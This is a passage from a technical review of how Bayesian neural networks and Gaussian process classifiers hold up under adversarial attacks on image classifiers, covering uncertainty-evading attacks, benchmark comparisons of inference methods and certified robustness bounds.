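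Waegemans (2021), in *Adversarial Attacks on Gaussian Processes*, avoided a trained feature extractor by using the GP that a convolutional network becomes when it has infinitely many channels. Its kernel compares images patch by patch, layer by layer, as the network would, so it suits images better than an RBF kernel on raw pixels. This GP was more robust to FGSM attacks on MNIST than an ordinary convolutional network, but it required far more computation.

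The extra robustness need not come from the return to uniform predictions that makes RBF kernels attractive. The infinite network uses rectified linear units, which set negative inputs to zero and leave positive inputs unchanged. Without bias terms, doubling every pixel value therefore doubles every score. The classifier becomes more confident as the image gets brighter, as it would with a linear kernel.

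## Does the rise in uncertainty survive an attacker who takes account of it?

In most published tests, the rise in uncertainty doesn't survive. When researchers gave the attacker the extra goal of keeping uncertainty low, they usually found inputs that the classifier labelled wrongly and confidently. Some of these inputs needed larger changes than ordinary adversarial examples, and the size of that extra change is how much protection the uncertainty provides. Tests that use only attacks aimed at misclassification can't measure this protection, even if a detector catches every attack.

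### What a rejection rule costs the attacker

Suppose a system rejects every input whose uncertainty $U$ is above a threshold $\tau$. For a clean input $x$ with label $y$, let $\hat{y}$ be the predicted label and define two distances:

$$d_{\text{wrong}} = \min\{\|\delta\| : \hat{y}(x+\delta) \neq y\}, \qquad d_{\text{accepted}} = \min\{\|\delta\| : \hat{y}(x+\delta) \neq y \text{ and } U(x+\delta) \le \tau\}.$$

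The nearest wrongly labelled input lies at distance $d_{\text{wrong}}$, and the nearest one that also has low uncertainty lies at distance $d_{\text{accepted}}$. The second distance can't be smaller than the first, because the input has to meet one more condition. The standard Carlini-Wagner attack searches for the nearest wrongly labelled input. If a detector flags 95% of the resulting examples, that input usually has high uncertainty, but $d_{\text{accepted}}$ could still be only 1% larger than $d_{\text{wrong}}$, or ten times as large.

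Such an input nearly always exists. A classifier that confidently recognises 8s will accept them, so an attacker who starts from a 3 can reach an accepted input labelled 8 by changing the image enough. The defence succeeds only if the change has to be so large that a person would notice it.

In the earlier example of a GP with two training inputs $2\ell$ apart, a variance threshold of 0.2 rejects the input at the decision boundary, after a move of $\ell$, but accepts the confidently mislabelled input after a move of $1.5\ell$. An attacker who knows about the threshold therefore has to move the input only 50% further.

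### The dropout detector

Carlini and Wagner (2017), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Easily Detected*, measured this for ten detectors from seven papers, including the dropout-uncertainty detector of Feinman and colleagues. That detector runs the network repeatedly with dropout (30 times in this test) and sums the variances of the class probabilities. On MNIST, with a threshold of 0.02, it caught 96% of examples from FGSM and another early attack, with false alarms on fewer than 1% of clean digits.

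The threshold is strict. If 29 passes give one class a probability of 1 and the 30th gives another class a probability of 1, the summed variance is $2 \times \tfrac{1}{30} \times \tfrac{29}{30} = 0.064$, more than three times the threshold. Examples near the decision boundary are therefore easy to catch, because the passes tend to fall on both sides of it.

The detector still caught 60% of the examples in Carlini and Wagner's first attempt to evade it. Their objective included the variance itself, which is computed from probabilities instead of logits, and the optimiser couldn't balance it against the size of the change to the input. They then switched to an objective that rewarded agreement on the wrong label among many dropout networks, because the variance is low when the networks agree. This attack succeeded 98% of the time.

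| | MNIST | CIFAR-10 |
|---|---|---|
| Share of misclassification-only Carlini-Wagner examples caught | 75% | 95% |
| Average $L_2$ change without the detector | 2.05 | about 0.2 |
| Average $L_2$ change needed to evade the detector | 3.68 | 1.1 |

On MNIST, the attacker had to make an 80% larger change to the image, close to the point where people begin to see it. On CIFAR-10, the change grew about fivefold but remained invisible because it had been so small before. The detector looked better on CIFAR-10 than on MNIST when the attacker ignored it, but gave less useful protection on CIFAR-10 when the attacker took it into account.

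Carlini and Wagner called dropout by far the most effective of the ten defences, and the only one "not completely broken". They also wrote that it required the largest distortion, but their figure for Feinman and colleagues' density detector on MNIST is slightly larger, at 3.81. Dropout was well ahead on CIFAR-10, where the density detector was useless because 80% of adversarial examples looked more typical of the data than the original images did.

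They attributed the extra distance to the randomness of dropout. The attacker doesn't know which units dropout will remove, so the example has to fool many versions of the network, much as a transfer attack has to fool a network the attacker can't see. On CIFAR-10, transferable examples need about four times as much change as others. Also hiding the network's parameters adds little protection. On MNIST, examples made against one dropout network fooled another, trained on different data, 90% of the time. This rose to 98% when the average change was 4.23.

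An attacker can also use a model's reported uncertainty to find inputs where that uncertainty fails. Gal and Smith did this for dropout uncertainty, with an attack that uses only the model's reported confidence and no gradients. It produced meaningless images that the model labelled confidently. The examples they show are hand-picked, but they demonstrate that such an attack is possible.

### Confident mistakes by Gaussian process classifiers

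For GP classifiers, Grosse, Smith and colleagues (2018), in *The Limitations of Model Uncertainty in Adversarial Settings*, set a stricter goal than a fixed threshold. They looked for the smallest change, in $L_2$ distance, that met two conditions:

- The classifier gives the wrong label with a confidence above 0.95.
- The uncertainty is no higher than it was on the clean input.

They called the results high-confidence-low-uncertainty examples. Any uncertainty threshold that accepts the clean input also accepts the altered one. For example, if the clean input has a latent mean of 2 and a latent variance of 0.1, the attacker needs a mean below −1.73 with a variance of at most 0.1.

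Grosse and colleagues attacked GP classifiers rather than Bayesian neural networks, whose uncertainty changes too irregularly to optimise against easily. They trained each classifier on 750 examples, using five two-class tasks: spam detection, MNIST 1 vs 9 and 3 vs 8, and two pairs of clothing types from FashionMNIST. They reported a 100% success rate, although the confidence often ended near 0.948, just short of the target, which makes little practical difference.

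The condition on uncertainty barely increased the size of the change. The table compares the average change per feature with and without the condition.

| Task | High confidence only | High confidence and low uncertainty |
|---|---|---|
| Spam | 0.006 | 0.008 |
| MNIST, 1 or 9 | 0.053 | 0.053 |
| MNIST, 3 or 8 | 0.029 | 0.030 |

This is probably because high latent variance lowers confidence, so an attack that aims for high confidence already tends to avoid high variance. Still, on four of the five tasks, uncertainty was lower when the attack targeted it than when the attack targeted only confidence.

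Grosse and colleagues then gave the examples to three other models: a GP classifier trained on different data, an ordinary network and a Bayesian neural network. All three became less accurate. On clean inputs and on transferred Carlini-Wagner examples, the Bayesian network was generally uncertain when it was wrong. On the new examples this pattern reversed. The network made many mistakes with high confidence and low variance, and gave some correct answers with low confidence. The attack did not use the Bayesian network, so the network's uncertainty must have depended on some of the same features as the GP's.

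Grosse and colleagues concluded that these measures can't serve as a defence, but five small tasks don't support so general a conclusion. The attack had no perturbation budget, and a large enough change to an input can make the wrong label right. On the task of telling trousers from ankle boots, the attack changed each feature by 0.194 on average, ten times as much as for sandals and sneakers. The published pictures show the examples with the smallest changes, and most of these still look like their originals. The results for the Bayesian network are normalised histograms, which don't give the share of examples that a particular threshold would miss.

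It is also unclear how the transfer result would carry over to photographs. With ten classes, an attacker has nine wrong labels to choose from, which should help. But a GP trained on 750 images would approximate a large network poorly, so fewer adversarial examples would probably transfer. The result against the GP classifiers themselves is more convincing. An RBF kernel makes a classifier uncertain far from its training data, and the attacker avoided this by finding inputs that the classifier mislabelled but was still confident about.

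### Damaging the uncertainty and leaving the labels alone

In *Disrupting Deep Uncertainty Estimation Without Harming Accuracy*, Galil and El-Yaniv present an attack that makes a classifier more confident in the answers it already gets wrong and less confident in those it gets right, without causing new mistakes. They give the example of a lender that grants loans only to the applicants its model is most confident will repay. An attacker could lead the lender to choose bad borrowers without changing the model's accuracy.

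They measured the damage on the 50,000 ImageNet validation images by the error rate among accepted images, averaged over all rejection rates. If the uncertainty ranked the images at random, this average would equal the model's ordinary error rate $e$. In the worst ranking, where every wrong answer is rated less uncertain than every right one, it would be $e + e\log(1/e)$.

For EfficientNet-B0, a compact image classifier, $e$ is 22.3%, so the worst possible average is 55.8%. The average was 6.9% on clean images and rose to 55.3% when an attacker with full access to the model targeted its softmax confidence. After the attack, nearly all of the most confident 20% of predictions were wrong. The attack changed each colour value by an average of 0.0026 on a scale from 0 to 1, less than one brightness level out of 256.

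The attack also worked without access to the model's parameters. The next table shows the average error when the attacker used other networks as substitutes, with a budget of 0.05.

| Model and uncertainty measure | Clean | Attacked | Random order |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50, softmax | 7.0% | 45.7% | 24.0% |
| Ensemble of five ResNet-50s | 6.4% | 38.1% | 22.4% |
| MobileNetV2, softmax | 9.0% | 31.8% | 28.2% |
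| MobileNetV2, dropout with 30 passes | 9.5% | 27.5% | 28.2% |

Ensembles and dropout reduced the damage, but neither preserved a useful ranking. The ranking from dropout ended up about as good as random order, and ten passes worked about as well as 30. At larger budgets, attacking the ordinary softmax with dropout switched off did more harm than attacking the dropout entropy directly. Randomness had hindered Carlini and Wagner much more, probably because they had to push inputs across the decision boundaries of nearly all the dropout networks, whereas this attack only has to move inputs without crossing a boundary.

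A practical limitation is that the attacker has to know which predictions are correct. The overconfidence attack of Ledda and colleagues doesn't require this. All the uncertainty methods they tested were vulnerable to it, deep ensembles the most and Monte Carlo dropout the least.

### Attacks on the whole predictive distribution

Arce and colleagues developed a more general attack for Bayesian models. The attacker chooses a target distribution $\pi_A(y)$ and looks for an input, within $L_2$ distance $\varepsilon$ of the original, whose prediction comes as close to it as possible:

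$$\min_{\|x'-x\|_2 \le \varepsilon} \mathrm{KL}\big[\pi_A(y)\,\|\,p(y \mid x', \mathcal{D})\big].$$

The attack raises the entropy if its target gives every class equal probability, and lowers it if the target puts all the probability on one class $t$. In the second case the expression reduces to $-\log p(y=t \mid x', \mathcal{D})$, the usual loss for steering an averaged prediction towards a chosen class. An ordinary targeted attack, pursued far enough, therefore also lowers the entropy.

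They tested a variational network with two hidden layers of ten units, trained on MNIST. On clean images, its entropy was low for digits and higher for notMNIST, a set of letters from A to J in the same format. The attacks raised the entropy of the digits and lowered that of the letters. A change of $L_2$ size 0.5, or 0.018 per pixel if spread evenly over the 784 pixels, nearly erased the entropy gap between the two sets. When the system kept only the images with the lowest entropy, its accuracy fell sharply at every rejection rate.

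Lowering the entropy for letters was harder than raising it for digits. This makes sense because moving a digit towards a decision boundary is enough to raise its entropy, while a confident label for a letter requires the sampled networks to agree on one digit. An attacker who wants to get past a rejection rule has to lower the entropy, which is the harder task.

The experiment is only indirect evidence about adversarial examples. None of the attacks was designed to make the network give a digit a wrong label with low entropy, and letters have no correct label in this task. The network also has only about 8,000 weights, so larger networks may not share its weakness.

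Arce and colleagues' linear regression experiments show more clearly what makes uncertainty easy to change. With 1,000 data points, 700 of them for training, and two independent features, nearly all the predictive variance came from a fixed noise term, and the attack couldn't raise the variance. With only ten points, it could, mostly by moving inputs away from the data. It also succeeded with 1,000 points when the two features had a correlation of about 0.98, because the data then left the model poorly determined in one direction. Raising epistemic uncertainty thus requires a direction in which the training data vary little, and images have many such directions.

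Their results for attackers with partial knowledge were mixed. In the small linear regression, an attacker with different training data and a different prior failed to raise the variance at any budget. For a small Bayesian network that predicted wine quality, attackers who had the wrong architecture or a third of the data could still shift the whole distribution. Only an attacker restricted to the seven least informative of the eleven features did much worse.

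### Tests from 2025 and 2026

A larger network was no safer in the follow-up study. Arce, Naveiro and Ríos Insua (2025), in *A unified Bayesian framework for adversarial robustness*, attacked a variational convolutional network on MNIST with an $L_2$ budget of 2. The table shows the results for the network without added defence.

| Attack | Accuracy | Average log probability of the correct digit | Typical probability |
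|---|---|---|---|
| None | 96% | −0.12 | 0.89 |
| PGD, 50 steps | 6% | −16.33 | 0.00000008 |
| Raising the entropy | 89% | −0.41 | 0.66 |

PGD left the correct digit with almost no probability, so it was no longer a serious candidate. The entropy could still be high or low, depending on how the wrong digits shared the remaining probability. The entropy attack left most predicted labels unchanged but made the network less confident in them, so a system that rejects uncertain inputs would reject more correct answers.

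Some models become less uncertain under attack even when the attacker doesn't target their uncertainty. *Calibrating Uncertainty for Zero-Shot Adversarial CLIP* (2025) tested three attacks on CLIP, a model that classifies images by matching them with text. CLIP's predictive entropy fell under attack on most of the 16 datasets, and all three attacks usually reduced accuracy and entropy together. CLIP is neither a Bayesian neural network nor a GP hybrid, but the result shows that adversarial examples don't always raise entropy.

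Recent work still presents rising uncertainty under attacks that aim only to cause misclassification as evidence of safety. *Uncertainty Quantification In Surface Landmines and UXO Classification Using MC Dropout* (2025) reports that dropout uncertainty was 0.222 on a clean image and rose under FGSM from 0.278 at $\varepsilon = 0.001$ to 0.555 at $\varepsilon = 0.05$. It interprets the rise as a sign that the model can flag unreliable predictions. But FGSM is not designed to keep uncertainty low, so the test does not show whether an attacker could cause confident mistakes, which are the more dangerous kind in a minefield.

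Detection rates also depend heavily on the size of the perturbation. *USAD* (2026), a statistical detector based on uncertainty, had a detection rate of 1.000 against the basic iterative method at the largest perturbation budget, but 0.196 at the smallest. An attacker who can succeed with a small perturbation would have a good chance of evading the detector even without knowing how it works.

*AdROD* (2026) reports a more favourable result against an attacker who knew the defence. Its object detector for self-driving cars generates several versions of its own network and uses their uncertainty to select among them. The attacker tried to design a printed patch that would hide an object and also make the generated networks respond alike. The developers tried a wide range of weights for the second goal and found that the two goals conflicted, which impeded the attack. This is the right kind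 of test, but difficulty in optimising an objective is weak evidence that no evasive patch exists. Carlini and Wagner had a similar difficulty with their initial attack on dropout and overcame it by using a different objective.

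## How do the architectures and inference methods compare under the same attacks?

PGD destroyed the accuracy of every Bayesian neural network in the main benchmark, regardless of inference method. The methods differed more in the networks' predictive uncertainty on misclassified examples, where Hamiltonian Monte Carlo (HMC) did best. No comparable test covers GP output layers, so the three families can't yet be ranked.

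### The benchmark and its attacks

After correcting the earlier studies, Feng and colleagues trained their own networks with HMC, Monte Carlo dropout, mean-field variational inference and function-space variational inference. They used all four methods on a small convolutional network (CNN) with two convolutional and two fully connected layers, trained on MNIST and FashionMNIST. They also trained a ResNet-18 on these two datasets and CIFAR-10, but left out HMC because it needs too much computation.

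Every attack had full access to the model and used the standard $L_\infty$ budgets. At each step, the attacker drew ten networks from the posterior and followed the gradient of the loss on their averaged prediction. The final predictions averaged 100 networks. FGSM and 40-step PGD optimized only for a wrong label. A third attack, PGD+, optimized for a wrong label for 40 steps and then for low predictive entropy for another 40, staying within the same budget around the original image. It used the network's own prediction on the clean image in place of the true label. Feng and colleagues found it stronger than both 80 steps of ordinary PGD and an attack that optimized a weighted sum of the two goals.

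They changed the attack for the dropout network from the cats-and-dogs study because its gradients shrank during PGD. They first attacked it with dropout switched off, then lowered the uncertainty with dropout on. This version cut accuracy to 2%.

The next table gives the accuracy of the benchmark networks under PGD.

| Dataset and network | Deterministic | HMC | Dropout | Mean-field | Function-space |
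|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, CNN | 1.10% | 0.57% | 0.52% | 0.64% | 0.60% |
| FashionMNIST, CNN | 8.02% | 6.73% | 5.37% | 5.50% | 5.45% |
| CIFAR-10, ResNet-18 | 4.74% | not tested | 4.23% | 5.25% | 5.18% |

The deterministic CNN did slightly better than all four Bayesian ones on both datasets, but the gaps are too small to matter in practice. The Bayesian networks had no clear lead at smaller budgets either. Accuracy there varied a lot with the random seed and training settings, so a study that trained one network of each kind could easily find a difference in either direction.

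### Uncertainty under the three attacks

Feng and colleagues measured detection by average selective accuracy, using predictive entropy to decide which images to reject.

| Dataset and network | Method | FGSM | PGD | PGD+ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, CNN | HMC | 86.7 | 63.2 | 60.2 |
| | Dropout | 83.3 | 24.6 | 27.3 |
| | Mean-field | 75.0 | 35.3 | 20.3 |
| | Function-space | 88.5 | 38.8 | 17.5 |
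| FashionMNIST, CNN | HMC | 76.2 | 47.7 | 41.3 |
| | Dropout | 75.3 | 31.9 | 28.9 |
| | Mean-field | 62.0 | 30.7 | 24.9 |
| | Function-space | 69.6 | 30.9 | 24.2 |
| CIFAR-10, ResNet-18 | Dropout | 77.0 | 22.9 | 19.7 |
| | Mean-field | 82.4 | 19.8 | 19.9 |
| | Function-space | 85.2 | 20.8 | 20.1 |

Under FGSM, predictions on attacked images were at least as uncertain as those on clean images, and accuracy rose as the system rejected more inputs. Under PGD, most methods were less uncertain on attacked images than on clean ones, and accuracy fell as the system rejected more. Random rejection would score about 50 against PGD, but nearly all the scores are far lower, so the system was rejecting clean images first. PGD had this effect even though it does not target uncertainty.

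The FGSM scores are harder to compare because they also count attacked images that the networks still classified correctly. The following table subtracts the score of random rejection, which is the average of the accuracies on clean and attacked images.

| Dataset and method | Accuracy on FGSM images | Random rejection | Actual score | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, HMC | 21.4% | 60.4 | 86.7 | 26.3 |
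| MNIST, dropout | 10.2% | 54.8 | 83.3 | 28.5 |
| MNIST, mean-field | 2.6% | 50.9 | 75.0 | 24.1 |
| MNIST, function-space | 41.9% | 70.6 | 88.5 | 17.9 |
| CIFAR-10, dropout | 26.5% | 60.3 | 77.0 | 16.7 |
| CIFAR-10, mean-field | 37.2% | 66.0 | 82.4 | 16.4 |
| CIFAR-10, function-space | 43.9% | 68.7 | 85.2 | 16.5 |

Function-space inference had the highest score on MNIST, above even the 87.5 that Feng and colleagues give for a perfect detector, yet its uncertainty added the least. It also had less to add. With that accuracy, a perfect detector would score 95.2, so function-space inference achieved 73% of the possible gain, compared with 87% for dropout. On CIFAR-10, the gains were almost identical, and most of the difference between the scores comes from accuracy. (The dropout figure for MNIST may be wrong, because the paper prints the same FGSM accuracy, 10.19%, for the CNN and the ResNet-18.)

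The ranking of the methods on MNIST also depends on the attack. Function-space inference came first under FGSM and last under PGD+, the strongest attack. Its score fell from 38.8 under PGD to 17.5 under PGD+, and the mean-field score fell from 35.3 to 20.3. These networks kept some useful uncertainty under PGD, but an attacker who targeted that uncertainty could remove most of it within the same budget.

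Dropout's score on MNIST was slightly higher under PGD+ than under PGD. This may be partly chance, but the second stage of PGD+ minimizes only entropy, so it could also move a few images back to the correct label.

### How well did HMC hold up?

HMC on MNIST is the one clear exception to the general failure. It scored 60.2 under PGD+, which is about 30% of the way from random rejection to a perfect detector if PGD+ left its accuracy as low as PGD did. Feng and colleagues overlook this exception when they summarise all methods as failing and coming close to the minimum score. But 60.2 is still poor protection, and on FashionMNIST, HMC scored below 50 like the other methods, though it was 12 points ahead of the next best.

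HMC was also less confident in its mistakes than the other methods. Feng and colleagues averaged the negative log probability of the correct label over the images that the system had not rejected. For MNIST under PGD+, the average was 4.45 for HMC and between 10.0 and 10.8 for the others, which corresponds to typical probabilities of about 0.01 and 0.00002 to 0.00004. HMC was less confident on clean digits too, with a typical probability of 0.82 for the correct label, compared with at least 0.98 for the others. This lower overall confidence improves HMC's log probability under attack but can't explain its selective accuracy, which depends only on the order in which the system rejects images.

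HMC also did best when the attack targeted uncertainty rather than labels. Feng and colleagues showed the MNIST networks clothing images, which they should be uncertain about, and used PGD to lower that uncertainty. Before the attack, all four methods scored about 84 at recognising the images as unfamiliar, with function-space inference marginally the best. Afterwards HMC scored 47.2, dropout 20.0, mean-field inference 18.0 and function-space inference 15.5, so a good result on ordinary unfamiliar data didn't predict resistance to an attack.

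These results may not be due to exact Bayesian inference. One reason is that, according to the paper, HMC was feasible only for a CNN with about 100,000 weights. The layer sizes in the paper's appendix imply more than 400,000, but that is still small compared with a ResNet-18. It is unknown whether a larger network sampled with HMC would do better or worse.

The sampling may also have been too short. According to the appendix, the sampler used only 10,000 training images and kept 100 samples, with 20 gradient steps each, after a warm-up of another 100 samples. Izmailov and colleagues used 70,248 steps per sample on CIFAR-10. With only 20 steps, the sampled networks could all be close to one another and unrepresentative of the posterior.

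Even these settings may not be the ones used for the network in the tables. According to the appendix, they gave around 96% accuracy on MNIST, while the main results give 99.26%. A network with 96% accuracy could reach a selective accuracy of at most 99.9 on clean images, but HMC scored 99.98. The detection results must therefore come from the more accurate network, and the paper doesn't explain how its training differed.

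A better attack might also lower HMC's scores. Feng and colleagues used ten sampled networks per step because that was enough to destroy the accuracy, but it may not be enough to minimise the entropy of a prediction averaged over 100 networks. If HMC's samples disagree more than those of the other methods, an average over ten of them is a worse estimate of the full average. An attack with 50 or 100 samples per step would settle this, but it would take much more computation.

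### The missing baseline and the effect of architecture

The benchmark gives the accuracy of deterministic networks under attack but no detection score for them, even in the appendices. Bayesian uncertainty failed under PGD, but without that baseline we can't tell whether it failed less badly than ordinary softmax entropy, or how much of its success against FGSM came from averaging over weights.

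Some of the differences between inference methods could also come from their priors. Mean-field inference used a prior variance of 1 for the weights, while function-space inference used a variance of 100,000 or more. According to Feng and colleagues, Blaas and Roberts (2021) found that narrow priors made a small mean-field network more robust but left it unable to fit the data, while wide priors let it fit the data but made it less robust.

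Switching from HMC to another inference method affected confident mistakes more than changing the architecture did. The table gives the average negative log probability under PGD+, where higher is worse.

| Method | MNIST, CNN | MNIST, ResNet-18 | FashionMNIST, CNN | FashionMNIST, ResNet-18 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dropout | 10.03 | 11.56 | 9.78 | 11.06 |
| Mean-field | 10.84 | 11.58 | 10.08 | 10.01 |
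| Function-space | 10.34 | 10.29 | 9.73 | 10.86 |

The ResNet-18 was worse than the smaller CNN in four of the six comparisons and about equal in the other two. It also did worse with random noise on MNIST, making some confident mistakes on noisy digits that the CNN avoided. For dropout, adding noise to half the images raised the average from 0.00 to 2.34 with the ResNet-18 but left it at 0.00 with the CNN.

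Feng and colleagues' CIFAR-10 scores give little support for their conclusion that function-space inference was the most robust method for the ResNet-18. Under PGD+, the three methods scored 20.1, 19.9 and 19.7, which differ by less than the reported variation between runs. Under PGD, dropout did best.

### Studies that found Bayesian networks more robust

Three studies from 2021 compared Bayesian neural networks with ordinary ones and reached different conclusions about accuracy. None settles how uncertainty changes under attack, but they help explain why results in the literature differ.

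Pang, Cheng and colleagues (2021), in *Evaluating the Robustness of Bayesian Neural Networks Against Different Types of Attacks*, reported the largest advantage. They trained plain and variational versions of VGG-16, a standard convolutional network, to recognise 43 kinds of German traffic sign and detect planes in satellite images. Some variational versions had random weights in every layer, and others only in the final classifier. The table gives accuracy with an $L_\infty$ budget of 0.10.

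| Attack | Signs, plain | Signs, Bayesian | Planes, plain | Planes, Bayesian |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FGSM | 28.8% | 53–60% | 45.4% | 56–63% |
| PGD | 2.4% | 73–79% | 1.8% | 21–28% |
| Momentum iterative method | 2.3% | 54–63% | 1.8% | 20–26% |

Pang and colleagues list FGSM and PGD as white-box attacks, but they made all the adversarial examples against the plain network and then tested the Bayesian networks on them, so for the Bayesian networks these are transfer attacks. In the sign results, PGD was far more damaging than FGSM to the plain network but less damaging than FGSM to the others, which is typical of transfer. This is probably because PGD's many steps exploited details of the plain network that the others didn't share.

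A second plain network with different random starting weights would have been the right control. If it had resisted the transferred examples just as well, which is possible, the advantage could not be attributed to the Bayesian treatment. The advantage was also much smaller on the plane images. On that two-class task, the Bayesian networks were only 21–28% accurate on PGD examples, so the attack fooled them about three times out of four.

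Pang and colleagues also found that making only the classifier random gave nearly the same accuracy as making every layer random. Without the weakness it shares with the other results, this finding would be encouraging for GP hybrids, which also concentrate their uncertainty at the end of the network. Pang and colleagues suggest that the posterior could warn of an attack, but their main results cover only accuracy, not uncertainty.

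In *Robustness of Bayesian Neural Networks to White-Box Adversarial Attacks*, Uchendu, Menart and colleagues (2021) attacked the Bayesian networks directly. They trained variational versions of VGG-16 and DenseNet-121 on CIFAR-10 and on photographs of aircraft from 30 manufacturers, then used FGSM and up to 100 steps of PGD. They claim that at least one Bayesian network beat the ordinary ones in every experiment, although they mention an exception on the aircraft images in their discussion. Feng and colleagues describe the improvement as marginal and note that neither Uchendu and colleagues nor Pang and colleagues released code.

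The difference may come from the attack. Zimmermann (2019), in *Comment on Adv-BNN*, warns that a Bayesian network can look robust because the attack ignores the randomness of its weights. Feng and colleagues give the example of a network by Zhang and colleagues (2021), whose code attacked one random sample at a time. When the attack targeted the averaged prediction instead and its other settings were corrected, accuracy on MNIST at a budget of 0.16 fell from 44.2% to 24.0% under FGSM and from 11.4% to 4.2% under PGD.

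Uchendu and colleagues included an attack designed for random models, with 30 samples and 40 steps, and still found the Bayesian networks more robust. However, they describe the attack as averaging over slight changes to the image, such as a tilt, and it isn't clear whether the attack also averaged over the weights. The PGD version took about 10 days on CIFAR-10 and 53 days on the aircraft images, which may explain why few studies run such tests.

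Uchendu and colleagues also measured calibration, which is how well a network's confidence matches its accuracy. They found that the Bayesian networks were better calibrated and infer that attacks are less likely to fool these networks, but they measured calibration only on clean images. The networks in Feng and colleagues' benchmark also had good uncertainty estimates on clean images, and PGD still reversed those estimates.

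Blaas's 2021 Oxford doctoral thesis, *On the adversarial robustness of Bayesian machine learning models*, reached the opposite conclusion about accuracy. According to Feng and colleagues, who call it the first negative evidence in the literature, it found no difference in robustness between an HMC network and a deterministic one on MNIST and FashionMNIST. Their own accuracy results agree, and their attack is better documented than those behind the positive results, so the negative view has stronger support.

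### GP layers, Laplace approximations and ensembles

None of the four methods in the benchmark has a GP layer. The most direct comparison between a GP hybrid and plain networks is still Bradshaw and colleagues' 2017 study, which used FGSM and the Carlini-Wagner attack, neither of which targeted the uncertainty. Searches of preprints up to October 2026 found no study that tested SNGP, DUE, a last-layer Laplace approximation and a deep ensemble against the same PGD attack and reported how their uncertainty changed.

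The closest comparison is by Zeng, Yue and colleagues (2022), in *On Attacking Out-Domain Uncertainty Estimation in Deep Neural Networks*. They attacked deep ensembles, adversarially trained ensembles, SNGP, DUE and DUQ, an earlier method that measures uncertainty with RBF kernels. Their attack targets the uncertainty on images from outside the training classes, and Feng and colleagues report that it broke the methods' ability to detect such images. This shows that a GP layer's uncertainty can be manipulated. But these images have no correct label among the training classes, so the results don't show what happens when an attacker changes a familiar image to get a wrong label.

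There is even less evidence on the Laplace approximation. Uchendu and colleagues cite a 2018 study by Ritter, Botev and Barber, in which networks with a Laplace approximation were less vulnerable to white-box attacks and better at expressing uncertainty. That study approximated the posterior over the whole network, so it is weak evidence about a Laplace approximation of the last layer alone.

Matched comparisons exist for ordinary images. *Evaluating Epistemic Uncertainty* (2026) compares ensembles, last-layer Laplace, dropout and SNGP on ten image datasets. *Uncertainty quantification for trustworthy deep learning* rates SNGP as one of the strongest single-model methods, on a par with ensembles for calibration and for detecting unfamiliar data. But function-space inference also had strong results of this kind and came last on MNIST under PGD+, so such results are a poor guide to how SNGP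 would behave under attack.

The review also notes that SNGP misses the uncertainty between separate peaks of the posterior, which an ensemble partly captures. An ensemble might therefore resist PGD+ better. A fair test would use the same backbone for SNGP and the ensemble, send the attack's gradients through the GP layer and include the softmax entropy of a plain network.

The last table gives the direction of the change in uncertainty for each family, compared with clean inputs unless it says otherwise.

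| Family | Attack | Uncertainty under attack | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| GP classifier | Single step | Higher on spam and on 1 against 9; not high enough to reject on 3 against 8 | Grosse and colleagues |
| GP classifier | Transferred Carlini-Wagner ($L_2$) | Never high enough to reject | Grosse and colleagues |
| GP classifier | Aimed at high confidence and low uncertainty | No higher, as the attack required | Grosse and colleagues, *The Limitations of Model Uncertainty in Adversarial Settings* |
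| GPDNN | FGSM | Higher, most clearly on MNIST | Bradshaw and colleagues |
| GPDNN | Carlini-Wagner ($L_2$) | High near the decision boundary, as in plain networks | Bradshaw and colleagues |
| SNGP, DUE, ensembles | Aimed at the uncertainty on unfamiliar images | Lower than before the attack | Zeng and colleagues |
| Last-layer Laplace | No matched test found | Unknown | |
| HMC | FGSM | Higher | Feng and colleagues |
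| HMC | PGD and PGD+ | Mostly higher on MNIST; similar or lower on FashionMNIST | Feng and colleagues |
| Four kinds of Bayesian network | FGSM on MNIST | Higher, and similar to the effect of noise | Rawat and colleagues |
| Dropout, mean-field, function-space | FGSM | Higher | Feng and colleagues |
| Dropout, mean-field, function-space | PGD and PGD+ | Lower | Feng and colleagues |
| Small variational network | Aimed at the entropy of unfamiliar letters | Lower than before the attack | Arce and colleagues |

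## Can uncertainty under attack be bounded or improved by training?

Uncertainty under attack can be both bounded and improved, but so far only on a small scale. For small GP classifiers, an algorithm can compute guaranteed bounds on the predicted probability when a few pixels change slightly. Training on attacked inputs makes Bayesian neural networks more accurate under attack, but few studies check whether it also lowers their confidence in the predictions they still get wrong.

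### What a certificate proves

When an attack fails, it shows only that one search found nothing. A certificate is a proof about every input within the perturbation budget, so no later attack within that budget can overturn it. For a two-class GP classifier, let $T$ be the box of inputs in which no feature differs from the test input by more than $\varepsilon$. The certificate depends on the lowest and highest probability of class 1 in the box:

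$$p_{\min}(T) = \min_{x \in T} p(y=1 \mid x), \qquad p_{\max}(T) = \max_{x \in T} p(y=1 \mid x).$$

If the classifier assigns the test input to class 1 and $p_{\min}(T)$ is above 0.5, the box contains no adversarial example. The same numbers also limit how confident a mistake can be. If $p_{\min}(T) = 0.3$, an attacker may be able to change the label, but the wrong label can't have confidence above 0.7. A system that rejects every prediction with confidence below 0.9 would reject every such mistake in the box.

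*Adversarial Robustness Guarantees for Gaussian Processes* (Patanè, Blaas and colleagues, 2021) computes bounds on the minimum of a nonlinear function over a box and tightens them step by step, because no general method finds the exact minimum.

### Bounding the mean and variance over a box

The calculation starts by bounding the kernel. As the input moves through the box, its squared distance to each training input stays between two known values. An RBF kernel is a smooth function of this squared distance, so two straight lines, one above and one below, can enclose its curve. For the kernel $\exp(-s/2)$, where $s$ is the squared distance in units of $\ell^2$, the lines are less than 0.027 apart if $s$ runs from 0 to 1, and less than 0.008 apart if it runs only from 0 to 0.5. Smaller boxes therefore give much tighter limits.

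The latent mean is a weighted sum of kernel values. Replacing each kernel value with the lower line when its weight is positive, and with the upper line when its weight is negative, gives a lower bound on the mean. The result splits into a separate term for each feature, so finding its minimum takes little computation.

The latent variance is the prior variance minus a quadratic expression in the kernel values. Solving a convex quadratic programme with standard software gives an upper limit on the variance. The lower limit is harder to find because the variance may have many local minima, and finding the lowest is NP-hard. Patanè and colleagues instead compute a safe underestimate by replacing each squared term with a straight line, which leaves $2N+1$ linear programmes to solve for $N$ training inputs.

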